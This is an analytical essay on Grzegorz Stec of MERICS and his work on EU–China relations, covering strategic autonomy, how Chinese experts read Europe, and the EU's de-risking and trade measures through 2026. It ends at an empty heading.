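# Grzegorz Stec on EU–China competition over technology and AI regulation

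## Who Grzegorz Stec is and what he studies

Grzegorz Stec is a senior analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, and heads its Brussels office. He studies relations between the European Union (EU) and China, both how Beijing sees Europe and how the EU's institutions and 27 member states try to agree on one policy towards Beijing. He deals with technology mostly as a matter of trade and security. Only a small part of his work is about the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and other people at MERICS cover AI.

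Stec trained as a China specialist. His staff profile, MERICS's *Grzegorz Stec*, lists three bachelor's degrees from the Jagiellonian University in Krakow (international relations, comparative studies of civilizations, and Asian studies), a master's in China studies from the Yenching Academy of Peking University and another in contemporary Chinese studies from Oxford. He also studied Chinese at two universities in Beijing. EIAS's *Grzegorz Stec*, his profile at a second Brussels institute where he is an associate researcher, lists an internship at the Polish embassy in Beijing. Before MERICS, he founded the EU-China Hub, a non-profit platform in Brussels, and co-founded a Beijing consultancy on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. In 2023, POLITICO put him on its "Power 40" list of policy influencers in Brussels.

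Descriptions of his research have changed a little over the years. In January 2024 ChinaFile, an online magazine, still described his work as covering the institutional framework of EU–China relations, the "strategic discourse" of the two sides and the EU's efforts to build a common foreign policy. MERICS now lists his fields as China's stance towards Europe, the EU's pursuit of a cohesive China policy, China's relations with individual member states (above all in Central and Eastern Europe), Chinese foreign policy and "hybrid interference", meaning hostile activity short of open conflict, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. The newer list includes more on security, but neither mentions AI.

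Rebecca Arcesati covers technology, digital policy and artificial intelligence at MERICS, according to its *Industrial Policy and Technology* page. Wendy Chang covers Chinese tech companies and emerging technologies, including AI. Stec is not among the eight experts on that page, and Chang, Arcesati and Altynay Junusova wrote MERICS's long April 2026 report on AI in robotics. Stec and Arcesati have co-written at least one briefing, but a MERICS paper on a topic such as China's rules for generative AI is evidence of his opinion only if he is named as an author.

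### MERICS and who pays for it

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, established MERICS in 2013, was its only funder until 2018, and is still its sole shareholder. According to MERICS's *Transparency*, the foundation supplied 52.6 percent of the 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros, and it is giving 12 million euros over the years 2024 to 2028. The German government began granting 500,000 euros a year in 2024. France and Japan support the research as "strategic partners", and the European Commission and several German and British ministries have paid for projects. Membership fees from 56 organisations, 24 of them private, brought in about 240,000 euros, roughly 6 percent of the budget, so corporate members contribute much less than governments do.

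The German parliament's lobby register has more recent figures (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). In 2025 the foundation gave about 2.14 million euros. The German Foreign Office, the German research ministry, the European Commission and the British Foreign Office together gave between 810,000 and 850,000 euros. The German Foreign Office made its grant under the federal government's 2023 China strategy. Part of the research ministry's money pays for long-term monitoring of Chinese progress in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology.

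The register also lists Stec as one of six people who represent MERICS in German politics. This is probably less like lobbying than it sounds. German law requires the entry, and MERICS reported no draft law that it was trying to change. It describes the activity as passing on its research in talks with politicians and officials.

Still, some of the governments whose China policy Stec assesses help fund his employer, and the head of the German Foreign Office's Asia division sits on its advisory board. According to its *Governance* document, MERICS takes no money from anyone who seeks to control its findings and keeps sole editorial control, which are the usual safeguards for a think tank. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a funder has bought a conclusion. If the money has an effect, it is probably on which questions the institute asks. Ministries pay for "options for action" for German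 and European decision-makers, and an institute with such clients will tend to ask what Europe should do about China and have less reason to ask whether Europe has misjudged the problem. Under the same document, views in MERICS publications belong solely to their authors, so the institute has no official line to attribute to Stec by default.

### The sanctions of March 2021

On 22 March 2021 the EU's foreign ministers sanctioned four Chinese officials and a section of the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau over human rights abuses in Xinjiang (MERICS 2021). China retaliated the same day by sanctioning ten people and four institutions. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists five members of the European Parliament, three national politicians and two scholars, Adrian Zenz and Björn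 Jerdén. MERICS was one of the four institutions, along with a Danish foundation, the Parliament's human rights subcommittee and the committee of national ambassadors that prepares EU foreign and security policy.

The ministry accused all of them of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of spreading "lies and disinformation". It cited no MERICS publication. It barred the listed individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted everyone on the list, and companies and institutions linked to them, from doing business with China. In its announcement, the ministry did not say what this meant for ordinary employees of a listed institute. MERICS rejected the allegations. In SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*, the heads of other institutes pointed out that China had sanctioned scholars and research bodies as well as officials,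 and called MERICS the largest European think tank devoted to China.

The European Parliament halted all official dialogue with China over the sanctions. Contacts resumed in late 2024 and led to Beijing's decision in 2025 to lift the sanctions on sitting members and on committees, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. MERICS, however, was still on the list at the start of May 2025, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

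All this gives Chinese officials a reason to dismiss what Stec writes, and some European readers a reason to trust it more. Neither reaction bears on whether his arguments are right. Two other consequences seem more substantial. Chinese officials and research partners are presumably harder to reach now, which matters for someone who studies how Beijing thinks. And when MERICS staff write about Chinese pressure on Europe, their own institute is one of the cases. Within days of the sanctions, MERICS said that China wanted above all to prevent Europe from taking a united stance alongside the United States or Japan, and that China had shown confidence in its position by retaliating a day before the US Secretary of State visited Brussels. This may well be correct, but MERICS was interpreting the motives of a government that had just sanctioned it.

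### What EU China policy is, and who makes it

In most of his work, Stec assumes that the reader knows the EU's formula for China: partner, competitor and systemic rival. It dates from March 2019, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the High Representative, its chief diplomat, proposed that the EU treat China as several things at once, along with ten actions for national leaders. The announcement by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, used four labels: a cooperation partner whose goals are close to the EU's own, a negotiating partner with whom the EU has to strike compromises, an economic competitor that wants to lead in technology, and a "systemic rival" that offers the world a different way of governing. In common use, the first two became simply "partner". The label is meant to depend on the policy area, so that the EU can work with China on climate change while competing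 with it over technology.

Commentators disagree about whether the formula still describes EU policy. The EU's ambassador in Beijing, Jorge Toledo, used all three terms in a speech in May 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions*). Two months later the foreign ministers adopted a paper on threats, the Council of the EU's *Common Understanding* (2026), which calls China "a critical long-term strategic challenge" and a "key enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine. Michael Malinconi took the new language to overshadow the old (China Observers, *The Evolution of the EU and NATO Discourse on China*, 2026). Contin Trillo-Figueroa argued that the ministers had kept the formula but placed it beneath an overriding judgment about security (*Europe’s incoherent ‘China threat’ posture is a threat to itself*, 2026). Contin Trillo-Figueroa's reading fits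 the circumstances better, because the EU's diplomats drafted the text as guidance for a general security strategy (Bermingham, *EU accuses China of seeking to reshape global order*, 2026), and only a month before adopting it the same ministers had reaffirmed "de-risking, not decoupling", which means reducing dependence on China and the security risks of dealing with it without cutting ties.

Several EU institutions and the national governments share these decisions. The European Council, made up of the 27 national leaders, sets the general direction. The Commission proposes laws and conducts trade policy. National ministers meeting in the Council of the EU, which is separate from the European Council, adopt the laws, usually together with the European Parliament. Trade measures normally need only a qualified majority, which for most votes means 55 percent of member states representing 65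 percent of the population. Sanctions and most other foreign policy decisions need unanimity, so a single government can block them. Governments also run their own diplomacy and are responsible for their own national security.

In June 2026 EU leaders gave the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, a mandate to develop new tools against a glut of subsidised Chinese goods, though Euronews (2026) doubted that their unity would survive Chinese threats of retaliation. In October Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for an instrument that would let the Commission restrict or cut off a trading partner's access to the single market. Konrad Szatters, in China Observers' *The EU’s Chinese October* (2026), drew attention to the "reversed" qualified majority they wanted, under which a measure goes ahead unless a qualified majority votes to block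 it. Because the ordinary rule requires a qualified majority in favour, the change would stop a few governments friendly to Beijing from holding up a measure.

National governments, meanwhile, follow their own China policies. *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026), part of MERICS's Europe-China Resilience Audit, describes how Czechia had one of the EU's more assertive, Taiwan-focused policies until a new government took office in December 2025 and turned back towards business with Beijing. The phrase "cohesive China policy" in Stec's profile refers to the gap between what Brussels announces and what the 27 governments do.

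### What he signs and what he edits

Stec's most regular output is Europe China 360°, a MERICS briefing on Europe's relations with China. MERICS's *EU-China* lists nineteen issues with bylines, and Stec shares the byline on sixteen of them. His usual co-author was first Francesca Ghiretti and later François Chimits, an economist. The joint bylines are good evidence that Stec stood behind the analysis, but poor evidence that any given sentence, particularly on economics, is his own. The same list includes reports and comments he wrote with colleagues. The only four pieces listed under his name alone appeared with outside publishers. The list also includes unsigned items, such as the newsletter MERICS China Essentials, from which a reader can learn nothing about Stec individually.

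The *EU-China Opinion Pool* is the easiest of Stec's formats to misread, because the opinions in it are not his. He puts one question to several experts and publishes their answers side by side. In the 2022 round, he asked whether the EU should update its "multifaceted" policy on China, and gave no answer himself. Justyna Szczudlik of the Polish Institute of International Affairs wanted to scrap the three-part approach, arguing that China's coercion of Lithuania and its endorsement of Russia's assault on Ukraine had made it simply a rival. Ivana Karásková, who founded the research network behind China Observers, wanted to keep the approach because it let the EU cooperate where cooperation served its interests. Alessia Amighini, an Italian economist, thought its ambiguity let member states contradict one another, for instance over Chinese takeovers of strategic companies. Stec framed the question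 and chose the five respondents, one of whom was a colleague, Bernhard Bartsch, MERICS's director of external relations.

Stec himself answered the June 2023 round of the *MERICS EU-China Opinion Pool*, in a reply he signed with Chimits and Ghiretti. The other four replies came from experts elsewhere, including Jerdén, the Swedish scholar on China's sanctions list, and Una Bērziņa-Čerenkova, a Latvian scholar and MERICS fellow. She argued that Beijing could discount pressure from Brussels by falling back on its bilateral ties with Europe's big trading nations. The three MERICS analysts credited the 2019 formula with helping to align the member states' policies and saw no need to replace it yet, but they thought its list of ten actions was out of date. They proposed a common EU method for assessing risks, "constructive yet assertive" engagement on subjects such as the green transition and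 debt restructuring, and regular checks on whether governments were carrying out what they had agreed, with possible updates every two years. An EU research grant paid for the project, and the analysts still criticized the EU's plan, though the criticism was mild and many officials would have shared it.

In podcasts and press interviews, Stec speaks for himself, but he has less room to qualify his claims, and other people frame the discussion. The introduction to MERICS's *EU-China relations in 2026, with Grzegorz Stec* includes the question of whether Europe should go on de-risking or "reconnect with China" as a hedge against Washington. That is the programme's question to him, and his own answers are in the recording and in the "resilient engagement" playbook that MERICS links beneath it. Newspaper quotations are shorter still, and reporters choose them. Some of his work leaves little public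 record. In February 2026 he spoke at a closed-door breakfast in Brussels with Jörg Wuttke, a former president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China and a member of MERICS's advisory board; MERICS (2026) published the topics and the speakers' names.

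## Strategic autonomy and how Beijing sees Europe

Strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act without depending on any one outside power. EU foreign ministers adopted the phrase in 2013, mostly with defence in mind, and the EU has since extended it to energy, digital infrastructure and supply chains. The term still has no precise definition, but ETNC (2025), a network of European think tanks, found that support for strategic autonomy is growing in most of the 22 countries it examined.

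The idea is so loose that people can disagree about whom Europe should be autonomous from. Stec thinks it should be autonomous from everyone. On the MERICS podcast in January 2026, he said that Europe should not see either the United States or China as the solution to the other. He pointed to the EU's trade deals with India and with Mercosur, the South American bloc, as ways of relying less on both. His central claim about Beijing is that when Chinese leaders and scholars praise European autonomy, they mean autonomy from Washington alone, because they attribute Europe's China policy largely to American pressure. If he is right, Beijing will expect each quarrel between Europe and the United States to soften Europe's China policy, and will see little reason to offer Europe concessions in return.

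### The claim from 2021 to 2026

An early version of the argument appears in a MERICS briefing of 28 April 2021, five weeks after the exchange of sanctions (Stec, Grünberg and colleagues (2021), in *EU-China Briefing*). Stec is the first of five authors on the cover, but the passage on strategic autonomy is unsigned, so it is safer to attribute it to the team than to Stec alone. On 7 April, President Xi Jinping had told German Chancellor Angela Merkel that he hoped the EU would judge matters independently and "truly achieve strategic autonomy". The MERICS team presented the Chinese account of that call alongside commentary by six Chinese specialists on Europe. They tended to describe autonomy as an escape from total dependence on the United States. When Merkel and Macron said that European and American interests did not fully coincide, the specialists took it as proof that Europe was looking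 for a "third way". In their view, Europe needs China as a counterweight to the United States, and the Xinjiang sanctions departed from Europe's real interests.

The team concluded that Beijing would remain confident of its position because it saw Europe as geopolitically dependent, and that it would use the vagueness of "strategic autonomy" to keep Europe and the United States from agreeing on China. Xi's words fit this reading fairly well. The team also used it to explain why China had retaliated so harshly, suggesting Beijing thought that if it could silence or isolate the people it saw as obstacles, Europe would return to the "correct" course. This explanation is a guess about Beijing's motive and has much less evidence to support it.

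Stec returned to the subject at the start of Donald Trump's second term, in a podcast (MERICS's *How China sees Europe during Trump 2.0, with Grzegorz Stec*) and in an analysis of February 2025 (Stec, in *China bets on a low-cost reset with Europe + EU-China trade tensions*). He wrote that Beijing was betting that pressure from Washington would drive Europe towards China and that de-risking would fade without major concessions from Beijing. He saw several signs that China would not make Europe a major offer. China had helped to bring about a breakthrough on an investment agreement with the EU shortly before Joe Biden took office in 2021, but it made no comparable move before Trump's return, even though talks on minimum prices for Chinese electric cars gave it an easy opportunity. It chose Lu Shaye, a former ambassador to France with a reputation for abrasiveness, as its special envoy to Europe.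 At the Munich Security Conference, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Europe should take part in peace talks on Ukraine, but this was already China's position.

The rest of 2025 went much as this analysis implied. China lifted its sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament, but Stec says it did not engage with the EU's more substantive requests. Xi went to Moscow for Victory Day but did not visit Europe for the fiftieth anniversary of EU–China relations.

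In January 2026 Trump was demanding Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, and the EU appeared ready to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure. This was a harder test of the Chinese view that Europe does not act for itself. Stec reviewed Chinese observers' reactions in a signed analysis of 29 January (Stec, in *China and the EU-US rift + Economic security + Car imports from China*). He found that the episode had partly surprised them, but that they still discussed strategic autonomy "almost exclusively as autonomy from the US" and still thought that dependence on America left Europe little room to act. Many expected Europe to turn back towards China, and most implied that it should loosen or abandon de-risking in return. Stec expected Beijing to soften its language and offer little else, because it thought Europe was desperate.

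In 2021 the experts wanted Europe to go back to the status quo. By 2026 their diagnosis had hardly changed, but they now wanted Europe to give up a particular policy, which the EU had adopted only in 2023.

### Reading the experts

Stec relies mostly on what Chinese specialists on Europe publish in newspapers, on news sites and through their institutes, much of it in Chinese. He advises EU decision-makers to read it as "an approximation of Beijing's assumptions and likely bargaining posture". This approach makes sense because China's leaders deliberate in private and many of these specialists work close to the state. Stec quotes, for example, Zhang Jian, vice-president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, and He Zhigao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state body.

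How Stec picks the experts is less clear. The 2021 briefing calls them "prominent" and gives no other criterion. Three of those six (Zhang, Cui Hongjian and Jian Junbo) appear again in the Greenland analysis. Returning to the same people helps show whether their views have changed, but it is weaker evidence of what the whole field thinks, because a reader cannot tell whether no one dissented or Stec left the dissenters out. For the July 2026 issue (Stec (2026), in *Europe China 360°*), he used a larger sample of more than 30 texts on Chinese exports. He gave the period and the approximate number but again did not say how he chose them.

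The newsletter Cross Purposes, which translates Chinese commentary on Europe, provides a partial check on Stec's selection. In its July 2026 issue, *Interpreting the EU's "Common Understanding" on China*, Xin Hua of Shanghai International Studies University attributes the EU's hostility to its acceptance of an American story about a "new Cold War" under Biden, which is close to what Stec reports. But two other scholars in the same issue give explanations that don't depend on American influence. Ding Chun of Fudan University puts more weight on Europe's fear of falling behind in innovation, and Zhao Long of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies thinks European politicians blame China to avoid difficult reforms at home. The experts in Stec's July sample also mostly blamed Europe's economic weaknesses. And Feng Zhongping, head of European studies at the Chinese Academy of Social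 Sciences, argued in 2023 that EU governments saw export controls and the screening of outbound investment as ways to gain autonomy from China. So "almost exclusively" seems too strong for Chinese scholarship as a whole, though it may well be accurate for the commentary on Greenland.

Censorship is a more serious problem. An expert who thought that Europe had sound reasons of its own to fear dependence on China, or that Beijing's support for Russia had been a blunder, would find it hard to say so in a national newspaper. When thirty articles agree, some of the agreement comes from what editors will print and what authors think it wise to write, so the articles can't be counted as thirty independent observations.

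Controlled commentary is quite good evidence of what Stec calls Beijing's "bargaining posture", because a government that controls the press will tend to let through arguments that suit its negotiators. It is much poorer evidence of Beijing's "assumptions", since Chinese officials may understand that de-risking is a European policy and still find it useful to call it an American one. Stec tends to treat the two together, but they call for different responses. A clear explanation might help if Beijing has misunderstood Europe, but it will achieve very little if Beijing is bargaining.

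Neither the 2021 passage nor the Greenland analysis compares experts' earlier commentary with what Beijing later did, so it is hard to say how often the experts predict policy correctly. Stec and his colleagues also use official statements and actions, such as Xi's calls in 2021 and the choice of Lu in 2025, and their argument is strongest where these agree with the commentary.

### The Chinese case and its blind spots

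The Chinese experts start from Europe's dependence on the United States for its security and much of its technology, which few Europeans would dispute. Zhang thought Europe did not dare to speak up even when Washington humiliated it. He Zhigao argued that Europe had gained nothing by sacrificing its interests in China to please Trump, since the pressure had continued. Stec thinks this probably refers to the EU's attempts to work with Washington on rare earths, the metals whose export China restricts. By this reasoning, if deferring to Washington brings no relief, Europe has little to lose by dealing with Beijing. Cui saw practical common ground in the green transition and in resisting American dominance over natural resources.

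In this account, de-risking makes Europe poorer without making it more independent, because replacing cheap Chinese products raises costs, slows the move to clean energy and makes European firms less competitive. Zhou Xiaoming, a former Chinese diplomat, wrote on the website China-US Focus in December 2025 that "protectionism disguised as regulation" would not bring true strategic autonomy. Dong Yifan, one of the six experts from 2021, argued there that the EU was sacrificing Chinese interests to signal its alignment with Washington, and that it overestimated its own leverage. An opinion article in China Daily in June 2026 argued that Europe should not "copy the US playbook" because a trade conflict is far easier to start than to end.

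Stec replies that these writers leave out Europe's own reasons for de-risking. The EU adopted the policy after assessing its own relations with China, and many of its complaints concern the structural difference between an EU economy organised around competition and a Chinese economy guided by the state. A change of US president doesn't alter those reasons. He also thinks that Chinese commentators badly underestimate how threatening Russia looks from Europe. Some even urged the EU to normalise relations with Russia, a proposal unlikely to appeal to Poland or Finland.

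Recent events support Stec on the first of these points. If American pressure were sustaining de-risking, the policy should have weakened as relations with Washington broke down. Instead the EU spent late 2025 and the first half of 2026 preparing more economic defences against China, while also resisting Trump over Greenland. Xin would answer that the EU's attitude is left over from the Biden years. That could explain why old measures survive, but it is a weaker explanation for new ones. Zhao's theory, that politicians need someone to blame, explains the new measures better, but it implies that the motive is European.

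China's case is harder to dismiss on costs. European officials can reach their own conclusions about China and still pay too much to act on them. Stec accepts a version of this point when he talks about "right-sizing" de-risking, but his account of Chinese blind spots doesn't establish how much de-risking is right.

### Three forecasts for 2026

At the end of January 2026, the host of the MERICS podcast asked Stec what to watch for in the coming year. Stec called prediction "a very big gamble". He said the EU would remain under pressure from both the United States and China, and much of the debate in Brussels would be about how to put de-risking into practice and how much of it Europe could afford. He also said Beijing would be reluctant to offer Europe a grand bargain and would prefer to "buy off support of individual countries".

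The forecasts about pressure and de-risking described trends already under way, so they were likely to hold. The forecast about Beijing's offers was riskier, although Stec did not define a grand bargain. A fair standard might be a Chinese concession on one of Europe's main grievances, such as industrial overcapacity or support for Russia, in exchange for a real change in EU policy. Nothing like that had happened by the end of October.

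Beijing courted European governments individually. According to the unsigned diplomatic tracker in the July issue of Europe China 360°, China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, agreed on 28 June with his German counterpart, Katherina Reiche, to revive a joint economic committee and set up working groups on trade, investment and industry. Wang Yi toured Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway in early July, perhaps to find out whether these free-trading countries would listen to Beijing's case against EU trade measures. The Polish think tank OSW also concludes that China exploits the interests of individual member states to obstruct the Commission.

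The claim that China is trying to "buy off" European governments is harder to support. European governments made many of the approaches themselves. Reiche had gone to Beijing in May to ask for more Chinese investment, and Lithuania was looking for a way to repair relations. Beijing offered Lithuania no inducement and instead demanded that it rename the Taiwanese office in Vilnius. If China was trying to buy the support of Germany, the most valuable government to win over, it had little success. Germany still backed stronger EU trade tools in June. Liu (2026) reported in *EU's 'talk-while-fighting' approach on China trade 'counterproductive'* that Germany also joined France in pushing for a rapid-response trade tool that would probably be aimed at China.

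Beijing also negotiated with Brussels, which is less consistent with the forecast. On 26 June a source at the Chinese commerce ministry was still casting doubt on the first meeting of a new trade and investment consultation mechanism (China Daily's *EU's stance clouds trade talk prospects* (2026)). Three days later Wang Wentao and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, launched the mechanism, with separate tracks for trade and investment imbalances, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. The EU wanted "tangible" results by October (Euronews' *EU sets October deadline to get 'tangible' results with China* (2026)).

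The two men met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October and announced 16 points of agreement. According to *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the main results included an understanding on trade in hybrid vehicles. This mattered because EU imports of Chinese plug-in hybrids had risen by 143 percent in 2025, according to an estimate in MERICS's January issue. Other points were promises to keep talking. The two sides would explore tariff cuts, continue the procedure that lets Chinese carmakers offer minimum prices for electric cars, and hold a third meeting in March 2027.

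This fell well short of a grand bargain and did not persuade the EU to change course. Within a week, draft conclusions for a summit of EU leaders combined further dialogue with an "urgent" request for new trade tools. Chinese analysts quoted by Liu condemned this as talking while fighting. Later that month, Wang Wentao told the chair of the European Parliament's trade committee that China was not the source of the EU's problems (Chen (2026), in *China, EU key forces in upholding multilateral trade*).

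Stec was therefore right that Beijing would make no grand offer, and partly right about the capitals. In January, the experts whose commentary he drew on wanted Europe to loosen de-risking before relations could improve. The EU had not done so by October, but Beijing still reached an understanding on hybrids. The commentary seems to have been a better guide to China's opening demand than to what it would accept.

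## De-risking and technology competition with China

Stec supports de-risking, which means keeping Europe's ties with China but making them less dangerous, and rejects decoupling, which means cutting them. For example, a European carmaker that gets all its batteries from Chinese firms is de-risking if it finds a second supplier elsewhere, and decoupling if it stops buying from China altogether.

De-risking is harder to separate from protectionism, which shields local producers from foreign competition whether or not the imports are dangerous. A rough test is whether the EU would want the same measure if the goods came from Japan. It has no obvious reason to keep Japanese equipment out of its mobile networks, so excluding the Chinese firm Huawei is de-risking. If it would tax cheap cars from any country, the tax is protectionist. Duties that offset a foreign subsidy fall in between, because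 they respond to a real distortion, but one that mainly threatens European industry rather than European security. Several measures Stec discusses mix the two, so Chinese critics who call the policy protectionist are sometimes partly right.

### The idea since 2023

After Germany published its China strategy in 2023, Stec used a round of his EU-China Opinion Pool to ask several experts what it meant for Europe to "de-risk". According to the introduction, de-risking involves limiting strategic dependencies, using the EU's economic defences more effectively and talking frankly with Beijing, while staying open to "un-risky" economic ties. This leaves open who decides which ties are un-risky, and the introduction acknowledges that the Commission and the member states disagreed about what the policy meant. In *De-risking Macron's China Policy Debacle*, an article for The Wire China, Stec asked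 whether the EU was as disunited on China as it seemed.

In October 2024 Stec and François Chimits reviewed von der Leyen's letters assigning tasks to the 26 proposed members of her second Commission. They expected her to continue an "assertive yet pragmatic de-risking approach". They thought her first term had focused on awareness of the problem and defensive measures, and that her second would put more into industrial policy and partnerships with other countries. The trade commissioner's job now included economic security, meaning protection against coercion, supply cut-offs and the loss of critical technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would handle cloud computing, AI and telecom networks, where Stec and Chimits expected her to confront Chinese interests. They also expected Beijing to try harder to divide the member states.

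Most of this held up well. The Commission proposed tougher rules on technology suppliers in January 2026 and an industrial law in March. But Stec and Chimits wrote of "necessary trade-offs" without saying what Europe would have to give up.

A short unsigned item in the same issue gives a better example of de-risking in practice. For an upcoming auction of green hydrogen subsidies, the Commission required projects to cap Chinese electrolyser stacks, the main component, at 25 percent. Chinese firms could still sell to these projects, but no project could depend on them entirely.

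### Four measures

In *Chinese experts claim Europe's own problems are causing China's export surge*, Stec (2026) listed four measures that he thought could reshape EU–China economic relations if the EU made them ambitious enough.

The Industrial Accelerator Act would add "Buy European" clauses, which steer public money towards goods made in Europe, and set conditions on foreign direct investment. These conditions could require a Chinese company that builds a factory in Europe to produce more of its parts locally or to share technology. The Act is the closest of the four to protectionism, since "Buy European" clauses also disadvantage Japanese goods unless the law exempts them. It was not yet law in mid-October, when EU leaders asked for faster negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for deeper reforms to tackle energy costs* (2026).

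In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would create an EU-wide list of high-risk suppliers, meaning technology vendors that the EU considers a security risk because of their ties to a foreign state. The list would limit these vendors' access to the single market. Governments now make very different choices about their own networks, and a common list would take away some of that choice. It would also be expensive for countries that have already installed a lot of these vendors' equipment. In July, Stec still counted the revision among the actions under discussion.

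The third measure, a "diversification instrument", would limit how far companies may depend on a single supplier. Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, called for it in June. He wanted to compel companies in critical sectors to look for other suppliers (Gijs (2026), in *EU trade chief calls for tool to diversify supply away from China*), and he modelled the idea on the Energy Union, the EU's project for making its energy supply more secure (Stan (2026), in *EU trade chief wants a new tool to break Europe's dependence*). The case for compulsion is that companies will probably diversify too little on their own, because a company saves money by buying from the cheapest source, while much of the damage from a cut-off falls on its customers and the wider economy. Two weeks after Šefčovič's call, von der Leyen said that the law might be unnecessary if companies reduced their dependence on China themselves,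 as reported in The News International's *EU moves to propose diversification law to cut reliance on China* (2026). In October she announced a "DiversifyEU" package for December.

The fourth is a solidarity instrument to spread the cost of Chinese retaliation across the member states. When the EU voted for tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China put tariffs on French brandy. Under a solidarity scheme, other countries would bear part of such a loss, and Beijing would gain less by singling out one government. Stec has warned for years that Beijing exploits divisions in Europe, and this measure deals with them most directly. It is also the least developed. Someone would have to decide which losses were caused by retaliation, and governments would have to pay for damage to other countries' exporters. In July Stec said the EU was still developing the instrument. EU leaders failed to agree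 on the next long-term budget in October, which has probably made a new fund harder to set up.

### Who is to blame for the deficit?

Most of Stec's July analysis is about how Chinese experts explain their country's exports to Europe. He found four arguments in more than 30 texts from mid-April to early July. All four concern overcapacity, or production beyond domestic demand, which China then exports, often with state support.

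The experts argue first that overcapacity is the wrong diagnosis. They attribute China's success to efficient supply chains, economies of scale and fierce domestic competition, and play down subsidies. They blame Europe's troubles on long-term deindustrialisation, expensive energy and weak innovation, and describe import restrictions as an "external remedy" for an "internal illness". Many add that the EU's goods deficit of 1 billion euros a day leaves out services, in which the EU has a surplus.

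Stec answers the point about services with figures for 2025, and he is clearly right that services offset little of the EU's goods deficit with China. The goods deficit was 360.6 billion euros, or about 0.99 billion a day. The services surplus of 21.3 billion reduced the gap by only about 6 percent, to 339.3 billion, or about 0.93 billion a day.

But the size of a deficit doesn't show whether a country runs it because its partner subsidises exports, because its own firms are uncompetitive, or because the partner's consumers spend too little. Stec also mentions the loss of roughly 500 manufacturing jobs a day across the EU, a figure that European leaders use, but some of those jobs would have gone anyway because of energy costs or automation. Estimates cited in MERICS's 2026 profile of Germany are closer to the evidence he needs. They put Germany's losses from Chinese competition between 2019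 and 2025 at 1.4 percent of real GDP and perhaps 400,000 manufacturing jobs, but they don't separate fair competition from unfair.

Evidence of distortion has to come from other sources. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, estimates that China's currency is undervalued by 30 percent, which makes all Chinese exports cheaper (EU Observer's *EU leaders to pick from menu of anti-China trade measures* (2026)). It also calculates that China produces roughly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing output and consumes 13 percent of global output. Comparing these two shares is a little misleading, because the production figure covers only manufacturing and the consumption figure apparently covers all output.

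Stec accepts that cheap Chinese parts have helped some European manufacturers, but says that Chinese exports increasingly compete with Europe's more valuable products. Figures in *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (Eyal, 2026) are consistent with this. Over a decade, the EU's annual deficit with China in industrial machinery grew from 71 billion to 206 billion euros, and its 6 billion euro surplus in chemicals became a 24 billion euro deficit. But the trade specialist Rafael Jimenez Buendía, writing in the same issue as Stec, notes that German exports of organic chemicals to China have fallen from around 20 billion euros to a few billion since 2022, while German imports of them from China remain small. Restricting imports would therefore do little to bring those sales back.

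The second argument, already familiar from Chinese commentary on strategic autonomy, is that Europe's measures will raise its own costs. The July texts also warn of retaliation against cars, machinery, luxury goods and farm products. Stec replies that the experts present a false choice, because the EU wants both to protect its market and to invest in its competitiveness. That describes EU policy fairly but doesn't address the cost, since companies that have to pay more for components will still pay more if the EU also invests in research. A better reply is that some of the industries most exposed to retaliation have changed their position. According to MERICS's profile, Germany's associations of carmakers and machinery manufacturers and its main industry federation all called in summer 2026 for more forceful EU action against unfair Chinese competition. They may be wrong about their own interests,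 but they have more reason than most to consider the costs carefully.

The third argument is that Europe can't keep up a common hard line. Ding Chun of Fudan University thinks policy could be "strong at the top but weak at the bottom", with leaders agreeing on a direction that governments then implement unevenly. Stec reports this without rebutting it, and it resembles his own warning of 2024. That year's vote on electric car tariffs shows how hard unity is to measure. Ten governments supported the tariffs, five opposed them and twelve abstained. MERICS wrote in an unsigned item that 22 countries "effectively supported" the tariffs, counting every abstention as a yes. Abstaining did help the tariffs pass, because only a qualified majority against them could have stopped them, but it also let twelve governments avoid taking a side.

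Finally, the experts call for dialogue. Stec objects that their proposals give few specifics and that none of the experts mentions that Europeans have raised overcapacity at the highest levels for more than five years, while China showed no interest in dealing with it. Three months later, China agreed to restrain its exports of hybrid cars. This weakens the claim that Beijing won't move at all, but it fits Stec's broader view that Beijing is unlikely to offer meaningful solutions without enough pressure, since the EU was openly preparing new trade tools at the time. However, a single concession on hybrid cars doesn't establish how much the pressure mattered.

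Stec concludes that Europe's trouble comes both from its own shortcomings and from distortions in China's economic model. He agrees with the Chinese experts about Europe's slowdown and insufficient stimulus. He argues that Europe must deal with the immediate pressure from China to give its domestic reforms time to work.

Stec's case for buying time is a version of an old argument for temporary protection. Industries that receive such protection often ask for more, and governments find it hard to refuse. Stec doesn't say how long the protection should last or what would show that it had worked. Without some such limit, his argument could justify protection indefinitely, leaving little difference between de-risking and protectionism.

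### Measuring exposure

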